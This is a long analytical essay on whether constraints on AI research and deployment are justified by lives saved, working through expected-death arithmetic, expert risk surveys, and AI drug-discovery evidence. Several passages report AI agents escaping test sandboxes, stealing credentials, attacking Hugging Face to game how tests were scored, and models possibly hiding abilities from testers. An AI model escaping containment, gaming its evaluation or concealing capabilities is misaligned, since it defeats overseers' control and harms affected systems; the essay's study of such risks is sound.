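# Can limits on AI research and deployment be justified by the lives they might save?

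## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A constraint on artificial intelligence (AI) is any rule that stops or slows AI research, training, release or access, including rules that companies set for themselves as well as those made by governments. People who want constraints often argue that they would prevent deaths, because advanced AI could help someone start an epidemic, or could escape human control and kill everyone. Opponents argue that AI may speed up medicine and make cars and other machines safer, and if so, some people will die during a delay whom faster progress would have saved. Since both sides appeal to saving lives, judging between them requires estimates of the lives on each side and some view about how to weigh them.

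The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder". He bases this on the technology's generality, describing AI as "a universal problem solver" and listing car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death it could fix. If one technology can do all this, slowing its development delays every one of these uses. He also counts the Precautionary Principle (roughly, the rule that a technology should not be used until its makers have shown it to be safe) among the enemies of progress, and treats "existential risk" as another slogan in a campaign against technology.

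Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the opposite claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI works on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. If anyone builds such a system with "anything remotely like current techniques", they write, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their forecast does not cover today's chatbots, or a superintelligence built much later with a far better understanding of how to control it. They also say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

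Andreessen objects to slowing any AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop one kind. A columnist for Fortune (2023) raised this difference the day after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. Calls for restraint have since become broader and less precise. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development" and "ban artificial superintelligence", two limits that would not sacrifice the same benefits.

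### Four kinds of constraint

A limit on a line of research forbids or controls work on particular methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes such a limit in its draft treaty, which MIRI frames as a deal between the United States and China. The treaty would restrict research on training methods that bring general-purpose systems closer to superintelligence, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across scattered computers. It expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. The number of lives lost to such a limit is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the restricted research would have found. The exemption for medicine lowers that number, but probably not to zero, because diagnostic systems also run on chips, and cheaper chips might have put them in more hospitals.

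A pause in training stops companies from making more powerful models, usually by capping the computation they can use. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring for any training run above 10²² FLOP and prohibit any run above 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark. The cap is therefore a tenth or less of the computation that companies have already used to train models in public use. The proposal still aims at "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Under such a pause, patients keep the benefits of today's AI but go without the improvements that the next models would have brought until the pause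 ends, except for any that come from special medical training runs, which the treaty body could authorise.

People disagree about how long a pause would last. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives most current progress and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. The disagreement affects estimates of what a pause would sacrifice, because a law meant to pause AI for two years could end up pausing it for thirty. Companies can also pause without a law, as some did with parts of their own training in 2026.

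A condition on release lets a company train a model but not offer it to customers until it passes a test. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote for itself. OpenAI graded each model's risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. The worst grade became the model's overall risk level, which determined whether OpenAI could release it. *The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, 2026) describes a looser arrangement with the American government, in which developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies examine their most capable models before release.

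If a model passes a release test, the public gets it late by the length of the test and loses the good it would have done in that time. If it fails, the loss continues until the company fixes the fault. A release test often sacrifices less good than a pause in training, but it also protects against less. It doesn't prevent harm that a model does before release, and TVW mentions reports of models that broke out of containment during testing and hacked into real companies.

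Under restricted access, a developer sells a model but restricts some of its capabilities to vetted users. Anyone might ask it about the symptoms of influenza, for instance, while only vetted laboratories could ask for help in altering the virus. This harms patients who would have benefited from the work of researchers whom the vetting excludes or delays, though the harm may be very small. But the same capability can be both dangerous and life-saving, as shown in the comments on *the costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Caution about large language models (systems, such as GPT-4, that work mainly with text) need not delay helpful AI with a quite different design. Yet one commenter thinks a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would already threaten human civilisation.

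### Counting lives on each side

The loss caused by a constraint is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose a constraint delays a new drug from June to September. A patient who dies in July dies because of the delay if the drug would have cured her, but a patient who dies in March would have died anyway.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that delaying AI would let people die whom it could have saved. They concede that delay would lead to deaths, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". Without limits on AI, the sick would still die, along with everyone else. They add that the sick could still be helped in other ways, such as by ordinary biomedical research and narrow medical AI. The first argument depends on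 the forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone, so it offers little to a reader who puts that risk at 5%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence, so forgoing it is not a risk-free baseline. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

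Since nobody knows which outcome will occur, both sides have to use expected deaths, which they calculate by multiplying the number of deaths in each outcome by its probability and adding the results. In Häggström's example, if releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He thinks this figure deserves serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply a very small probability by a very large loss.

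Differences between probabilities are measured in percentage points. When a risk falls from 10% to 8%, it falls by two percentage points, but also by 20%, since a fifth of the risk is gone. The two are easy to confuse. Across 8 billion people, mistaking the 20% for 20 percentage points would raise the estimate of expected deaths prevented from 160 million to 1.6 billion.

These ideas allow a short calculation. Suppose a one-year pause lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9.9%, and that without the pause AI would have prevented one in twenty of that year's ordinary deaths. These figures are invented, but the total number of deaths, about 62 million a year, comes from Bostrom's daily death toll.

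Lives saved: (10% − 9.9%) × 8 billion = 8 million

Lives lost: 1/20 × 62 million = 3.1 million

The pause saves a net 4.9 million expected lives. If it lowered the risk only to 9.99%, the first line would shrink to 800,000 and the pause would lose a net 2.3 million. In both cases, AI has the same 10% chance of killing people if nobody pauses, and the same potential to save them. The results differ because the pause reduces the risk by different amounts. The starting level of risk hardly matters, since a fall from 50% to 49.9% would also save 8 million expected lives.

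The 3.1 million in the second line should be reduced by 10%, the chance of catastrophe, to 2.8 million, because AI can prevent ordinary deaths only if it has not killed everyone first. For someone as nearly certain of catastrophe as Yudkowsky and Soares, the figure falls almost to zero, which is the numerical form of their reply about "the same people".

### Weighing lives, and limits on weighing them

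Anyone who subtracts one line from the other is already taking a moral position. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. A consequentialist who cared only about the number of lives would approve of the first pause above and reject the second.

Most people would want to know more than the number of lives saved. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are years of life weighted by how good they are. Ten years in a state of health rated 0.7, for example, count as seven QALYs. An AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages, whereas many of the deaths that better medicine would postpone come late in life, so counting in QALYs may favour the pause. But it can also weaken the case for the pause if the delayed medicine would have given old people many decades of good health.

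There is a further dispute about whose lives belong in the sum. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might never be born also count in full. Imagine a condition that leaves everyone alive and healthy but unable to have children. The first view registers the grief and hardship of the living; the second adds the loss of every later generation. So the two come apart most sharply over existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström reworks his one-in-a-million example with an estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people, and the expected toll rises from 8,000 to 10 billion. ("Deaths" is a strained word for most of these, since the people in question never live.)

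Other philosophers deny that an act is always right if it produces the best total outcome. They hold that rights work as side constraints, which are moral limits on what anyone may do to a person, even when breaking them would produce a better total outcome. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs. Almost everybody thinks the surgeon must not do it. Side constraints bear on AI because a company that releases a dangerous system exposes people to a chance of death, while a government that delays a medicine leaves people to die of a disease, and many moral theories treat the first as worse. Andreessen rejects that distinction when he uses the word "murder". A reader can accept his claim that slowing AI leads to deaths without accepting that it is murder.

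### The order of judgment

The first step is to make the estimates for a particular constraint, since a six-week release test and a treaty of unlimited duration require almost entirely different numbers. The second is to weigh those estimates under more than one of the views above, because a constraint that looks good under all of them is better justified than one that looks good only if the unborn are counted. Grace's opinion that the stakes of over-regulating AI are minuscule beside those of under-regulating it belongs to these two steps. If she is right, that is a strong reason to accept a constraint that lowers the danger, even one with serious drawbacks, but it does not show that any given constraint would lower it.

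The question of rights comes after the estimate of total lives at stake, because we need to know who would bear which risk, and for whose benefit, before we can ask whether anyone may impose it on them.

The last thing to check is whether the constraint would work. Suppose the first pause in the example has only a one-in-five chance of holding, and that if it fails, a rival trains the same model on the same schedule and the danger is unchanged. The expected number of lives saved drops from 8 million to 1.6 million, which is less than the 2.8 million that would be lost because of the pause if it held. The expected loss might also fall, because the rival's model could bring some of the same medicines. Whether it falls as far as the expected saving depends on who the rival is and what it does with the model.

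## Estimating the lives a constraint would save

The number of lives a constraint would save depends on how many people are in danger and how far the constraint lowers that danger:

Lives saved = people exposed × (probability of catastrophe without the constraint − probability with it)

The first term is about 8 billion for extinction, which would kill everyone alive, and 800 million for a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity.

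The new model in Häggström's example had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, or 8,000 expected deaths. Delaying it for a safety test prevents all 8,000 only if the test is certain to reveal the danger and the company then fixes it. If the test has an even chance of revealing the danger, the probability falls to one in two million and the test prevents 4,000 expected deaths. A test that always misses the danger prevents none, even though the risk before testing is the same in all three cases.

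The same formula works for smaller disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If the event would kill exactly 50 people, a constraint that prevents it would save 31 expected lives. Removing Häggström's one-in-a-million risk would save 8,000, so very unlikely disasters can account for most of the expected lives saved.

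The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, separates the total risk from the part that spending on safety could remove. His baseline is a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade or so, of which spending could remove at most half. For a population of 8 billion, the total risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, of which spending could prevent at most 40 million. Jones chose the 1% as a benchmark and did not measure it. He also tries other values for the removable share, from none of the risk to all of it.

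### What experts and forecasters expect

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest results, published in September 2026, it asked researchers in December 2024 how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

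Estimates vary widely around these averages. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the newer survey put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The choice of average also matters, because the mean is nearly twice the median. Someone who thought each researcher equally likely to be right would use the mean.

Multiplying either average by 8 billion would overstate the expected deaths, because the question also covers disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future but many people may go on living. Aaron Scher of MIRI left out disempowerment when he told TVW that the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". He also added the condition that we keep building it. The researchers weren't asked to assume that development would continue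 without restraint, so their answers may already allow for future laws. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suspects that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or seriously curb the technology.

If a researcher's estimate averages the risk with and without limits on AI, an answer of 10% could conceal almost any difference between the two. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that governments will impose a strict treaty, and puts the risk at 18% without it and 2% with it. Her average is 10%, and by her estimates the treaty would save 1.28 billion expected lives in a population of 8 billion. A colleague who sees the same chance of a treaty but thinks it would do very little might put the risks at 10.1% and 9.9%. He would also answer 10%, but by his estimates the treaty would save 16 million expected lives.

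In a question more directly relevant to constraints, AI Impacts also asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Their answers presumably reflect the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, so they do not isolate the effect of pace on catastrophe. But they do not support the idea that a researcher who sees a 10% risk must also want to slow down.

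The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to estimating a difference. It asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10%. A tenth of the people alive today is about 800 million, so the difference of eight percentage points amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths.

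The 64 million figure comes from experts comparing two possible worlds, not estimating what any rule would do, so crediting a constraint with all of it would be a mistake. Progress might be slow because the technology proves harder than expected, and that would hold back every developer everywhere, which few laws could do. Still, the forecasters' reasons offer some support for slowing down. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt, so a constraint that gave them more time could lower it.

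Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the risk with and without a constraint, but only in words. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as low under an internationally coordinated halt, and high if governments continue to regulate lightly or if the United States races to build advanced AI through a national project. These ratings are their own judgments, and "low" could mean 0.1% or 5%. They also give a halt a medium risk of locking the world into harmful values or an authoritarian regime.

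### How much depends on the question and on who answers

AI Impacts has worded its survey question in several ways. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that in 2023, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at about 10% or more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the finding as robust because three of the four versions produced a median of 5% and the other produced 10%. That is a fair reply to the objection that one odd phrase produced the whole result. But when the probability is multiplied by 8 billion people, the difference between 5% and 10% is 400 million expected deaths.

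The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has a deeper objection. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined to take part because many of the questions were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Comparing four questions about extinction does not address this objection, since all four put the idea in the respondent's mind. An open question avoids this problem. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that found little concern about existential risk. Portfolio reports that only 3% named it as their main worry in what appears to be the same survey. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about something else, so the low figure does not refute the high one.

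The choice of respondents may matter even more than the wording. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about one in ten replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. People who come to hear about the danger give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among a Harvard audience before the event began. The organisers had adapted the AI Impacts question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led some people to imagine AI without constraints. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, which Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises, three mathematicians at one Swedish university put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%. Others thought it low,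 and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, have often given very low figures. In an earlier tournament, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, the same as Häggström's invented figure. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. His estimate is more than 100,000 times higher, though the two forecasts cover different periods and AI advanced a great deal between them. The first implies 8,000 expected deaths and the second more than 800 million.

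Superforecasters' good record on elections or wars may not carry over to an unprecedented technology, while people who build AI may know more about it but have little practice at forecasting. Superforecasters are also not optimistic about everything. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, they put the chance of the smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, at 70% by 2050, which was higher than the experts' estimate and twice the public's 35%.

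### What stands in for frequencies

Extinction by AI has never happened and would leave no one to record it, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as insurers do for deaths in car crashes. Any probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, and further research could raise or lower it. Häggström recounts that physicists were in a similar position before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Three of them studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but wrote that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead anyway. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so any probability they gave it in 1945 reflected gaps in their knowledge.

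Much of that belief rests on an argument about machines' goals. Häggström argues that it is possible to build machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, and that companies may build them soon. If developers fail to give such a machine the goals they intend, it may pursue others. Almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon.

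The argument describes how a catastrophe could happen but includes no probability. Suppose it has three steps: someone builds such a machine this century, its goals conflict with human survival, and it wins. If each step has a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is 12.5%. At 90% per step, it is about 73%. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and the article attributes much of the doubt about the forecasts to their lack of detail. These objections are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate, but they do not show that the probability is close to zero.

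Tests of existing models provide some evidence about the second step. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes an experiment in which a model broke out of a simulated test environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete a task. Its developers had trained it in a setting where it could exploit flaws in its reward system, so its behaviour may not be typical. A model that passes its tests may still be dangerous because, as Häggström points out, testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from them.

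In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it. Other companies' models have also reached outside systems during testing.

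The incident shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in harmful acts their developer did not want, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It does not show that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or could have killed many people. Even if an AI designed a deadly virus, someone would still have to make and spread it. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that one misplaced step can make the whole process collapse. Financial Express notes that Hubinger himself rates the risk from today's models as low.

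How much the incident should raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how likely the incident would be if AI were never going to cause one. Suppose someone began at 10%, and the incident was certain to happen if AI is on course for catastrophe. If it had a 50% chance of happening otherwise, her estimate should rise to about 18%. If it had a 90% chance otherwise, because software under test often misbehaves, her estimate should rise only to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can read the same report and reasonably change their estimates by different amounts.

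A higher total risk does not mean that every constraint saves more lives. The attack on Hugging Face happened before any release, so it supports rules on how companies contain models during training and testing more than it supports release tests.

### How risk accumulates over releases

A risk that looks tolerable once may not be tolerable many times over. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, since AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release has a 2% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 35 times:

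Chance of catastrophe = 1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

This assumes that the risks are independent, so each release has a 2% chance of causing catastrophe whatever happened before. But the risks may well be correlated, because companies use similar training methods and the same flaw could affect many models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current methods contain a flaw that gives each release a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, and that without the flaw every release is harmless. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the total risk over 35 releases is now about 10%, because it can't exceed the chance that the flaw exists.

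Correlation also changes what a constraint achieves. Suppose a safety test halves the danger of each release, and 8 billion people are exposed throughout.

| | Independent risks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe over 35 releases | 50.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, with the test | 29.7% | 9.75% |
| Expected lives saved by the test | 1.7 billion | 20 million |

If all the releases share a flaw, the test mostly postpones the disaster. It makes each release safer, but at least one of 35 will almost certainly set off the flaw. A constraint that gave researchers time to find the flaw would do more good, because lowering the chance that it exists from 10% to 9% would save about 80 million expected lives.

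If the risks share a cause, a safe record is reassuring. In the example, ten harmless releases lower the risk of the eleventh from 2% to about 0.24%, whereas it would stay at 2% if the risks were independent. But the example assumes that later models are no more dangerous than earlier ones. Safe releases of weak models are little evidence that a much stronger one will be safe, and Häggström thinks the good record so far mostly reflects the models' limited abilities.

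### Where estimates go wrong

A constraint saves lives only to the extent that it reduces the risk, and the simplest error is to assume that it removes the whole risk. Someone who multiplies 10% by 8 billion and says that a pause would save 800 million lives has assumed that the pause removes all danger permanently. If companies resume training with the same methods when the pause ends, much of the danger may return.

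Estimates also go wrong when they ignore other developers. If five companies each had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the combined risk would be 9.6%. If one stopped and the others carried on as before, the risk would fall to 7.8%, saving about 150 million expected lives. If a rival took over the abandoned project, the saving could be close to zero. Barnett and Scher therefore want a halt to be global.

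Treating a guess as a measurement is harder to avoid, because every available probability is partly a guess. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right about the data, but her own article changes his "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shows how easily such numbers change in retelling. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was more candid about the difficulty. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

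A guess can look better supported than it is when many sources repeat it. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of human researchers. He thinks the models were probably repeating published polls and other human writing, and if so, their agreement adds almost no evidence.

This uncertainty is a reason to calculate with several values, especially for how much the constraint would reduce risk. A pause that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundred times as many expected lives as one that lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody has data to settle which figure is closer for a real pause, so anyone whose argument works only with the larger one needs to explain how the pause would achieve it.

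## Estimating the lives a constraint would cost

The lives on the other side of the calculation come out of the ordinary death toll, about 62 million a year on Bostrom's figures. A one-year delay would cost all 62 million only if advanced AI were certain to prevent every death in the world and the constraint held it back by the full year. Anyone who expects less than that has to multiply the toll by smaller numbers:

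Lives lost = deaths a year × share AI could prevent × chance that it would × years of delay to the benefit

Suppose there is an even chance that AI will one day prevent half of all deaths, and a constraint delays this by a year. The expected loss is 62 million deaths per year × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 year, or 15.5 million lives.

The share depends mostly on medicine. In arguing for faster biomedical research, OpenAI attributes 74% of deaths to cancer, heart disease, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases, which comes to about 46 million a year. The chance has to account for the possibility that AI never becomes good enough or kills everyone first. The delay to the benefit can be much shorter than the constraint, since a two-year pause in training might delay a new cancer drug by two years, by a month or not at all.

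Preventing a death means postponing it. A patient whom AI saves from cancer at 70 may die of a stroke at 75, so a delay that denied her the treatment would shorten her life by five years. The formula gives her death the same weight as that of a child who would have lived another 70 years.

### Why a slow start does not make delay cheap

A one-year delay could lead to many deaths even if AI would prevent few at first, because it postpones the benefits of every later year as well as the first. Suppose AI would prevent 2 million deaths in its first year, 4 million in its second and so on, up to 20 million in its tenth year and in every year after that. With a one-year delay, AI would prevent 2 million fewer deaths in each of those first ten years, or 20 million fewer in total.

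| Deaths prevented (millions) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the delay | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| With a one-year delay | 0 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Lives lost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The delay costs 2 million lives a year for ten years, or 20 million in all, which is one year of the full benefit. This holds however slowly the benefit builds up. Write B₁ for the deaths AI would prevent in year 1, B₂ for those in year 2, and so on. With a one-year delay, patients in each year get the previous year's benefit, so the total loss by year n is:

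(B₁ − 0) + (B₂ − B₁) + (B₃ − B₂) + … + (Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁) = Bₙ

All the terms cancel except the last. If the benefit took fifty years instead of ten to reach 20 million, the loss would be 400,000 lives a year for fifty years, which is again 20 million.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord derives a similar result for human progress as a whole. If everything good about the future arrives a little earlier, the gain is roughly the final level of value minus today's level, multiplied by the length of the shift, regardless of the ups and downs in between. A delay has the opposite effect.

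The result depends on counting every year equally and for long enough. Counting only the first five years in the table gives a loss of 10 million. Discounting future lives by 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, gives about 17 million if the benefit takes ten years to build up and 10 million if it takes fifty. Ord rejects such discounting, citing evidence that people choosing benefits for others, such as their children or future generations, hardly care when the benefits come.

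An estimate that counts only people now alive still includes most of the deaths in the first few decades, because most people die late in life and most of those who will die in 2060 have already been born. But hardly anyone who will die in 2130 is alive today, so if the full benefit takes a century to arrive, much of the loss falls on people who do not yet exist.

Ord's result also assumes that the shift does not change when humanity ends. If AI would end humanity, and delaying AI by a year postpones that end by a year, the delay is a gain in his simplest model because people get an extra year at today's quality of life and lose nothing later.

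A constraint on AI may also not shift the whole curve, because it stops only one of the things medicine needs. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which a few fields advance quickly but the others then hold them back. If hospitals, laboratories and medical databases keep improving during a pause, AI may make up some of the lost time afterwards. If AI caught up by year 5 in the table, 8 million lives would be lost to the delay instead of 20 million.

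### The optimistic forecast

The largest estimates come from people who expect AI to do the work of biologists. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and can direct experiments through robots or human assistants. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his prediction that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into 5 to 10.

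Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the time experiments take. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general.

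If he is right, medicine would advance by about ten ordinary years in each calendar year while the acceleration lasts. A one-year delay during that period would leave patients with treatments about nine years behind the ones they would otherwise have had, because medicine would make one year of ordinary progress instead of ten.

Some opponents of a pause go further and argue that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to about a billion premature deaths. At the present rate, 620 million people would die in ten years from all causes. Annual deaths will rise as the population grows and ages, but a billion is possible only if deaths average 100 million a year and AI could prevent all of them. If AI had an even chance of being able to prevent 30% of deaths, a ten-year setback would lead to 93 million extra deaths in expectation at today's death rate. That is still enormous, and comparable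 to the number of lives that the experts' forecasts implied slower progress would save.

Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he accepts that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed and that experiments on people often take years. A cure for cancer may therefore have a minimum development time that no amount of intelligence could shorten. Bostrom, who generally favours reaching advanced AI quickly, concedes more. He thinks systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, or AGI) are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach enough of the world's patients. His hopes for very long lives depend on superintelligence.

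### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 75 compounds from biotechnology companies built around AI had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests whether a drug is safe, 21 succeeded. Of the 10 that had finished phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 succeeded.

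The phase 1 rate of 87% is well above the 40–65% that *Redefining drug discovery* gives as the historical range, but the phase 2 rate is about the same as for other drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes this difference to what each phase tests. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but such a molecule won't help patients if its designers have misunderstood the disease.

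Better safety alone would still be useful. If these rates held, 35 of every 100 AI-designed drugs would pass both phases, compared with 16 to 26 of every 100 ordinary ones. But the evidence that AI improves safety is weak. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI companies work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are rarer anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves. The phase 2 figure also comes from only ten drugs, four of which succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%, so it cannot show that AI makes no difference.

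The most encouraging case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified the protein to target and designed the molecule, and the work before human trials took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, patients tolerated the drug well and those on higher doses had better lung function. A trial of that size cannot establish how many lives the drug would save.

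Other companies have had less success. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion, whose drug REC-994 had limited efficacy, and Exscientia, which stopped a programme after a competitor's results suggested that the approach did little. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI may mainly speed up discovery, leaving drugs about as likely to succeed in the clinic as before. OpenAI puts the average time in trials at roughly seven and a half years. For a drug that takes that long, cutting the earlier work by three years would shorten the whole path from about 12 years to 9.

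These results concern AI used as a specialised tool, mostly with methods several years old. Amodei's forecast is about AI that runs the whole research process, including choosing which biological ideas to test, so mediocre phase 2 results do not refute it. However, they do mean the forecast has little support yet from patients' outcomes.

### Long trials and slow distribution

In a recent interview, Amodei suggested that better drugs would bring clinical trials down to about one year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see whether the patients get better. To show that an anti-ageing drug prevents deaths, they would have to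 follow many people for decades.

Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is a test case for her argument. Studies in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and about 84% of the final, phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet Teslo finds only two of these drugs in late-stage development, which suggests that good candidates aren't enough to attract investment and speed up medicine. Fractures are rare enough that a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

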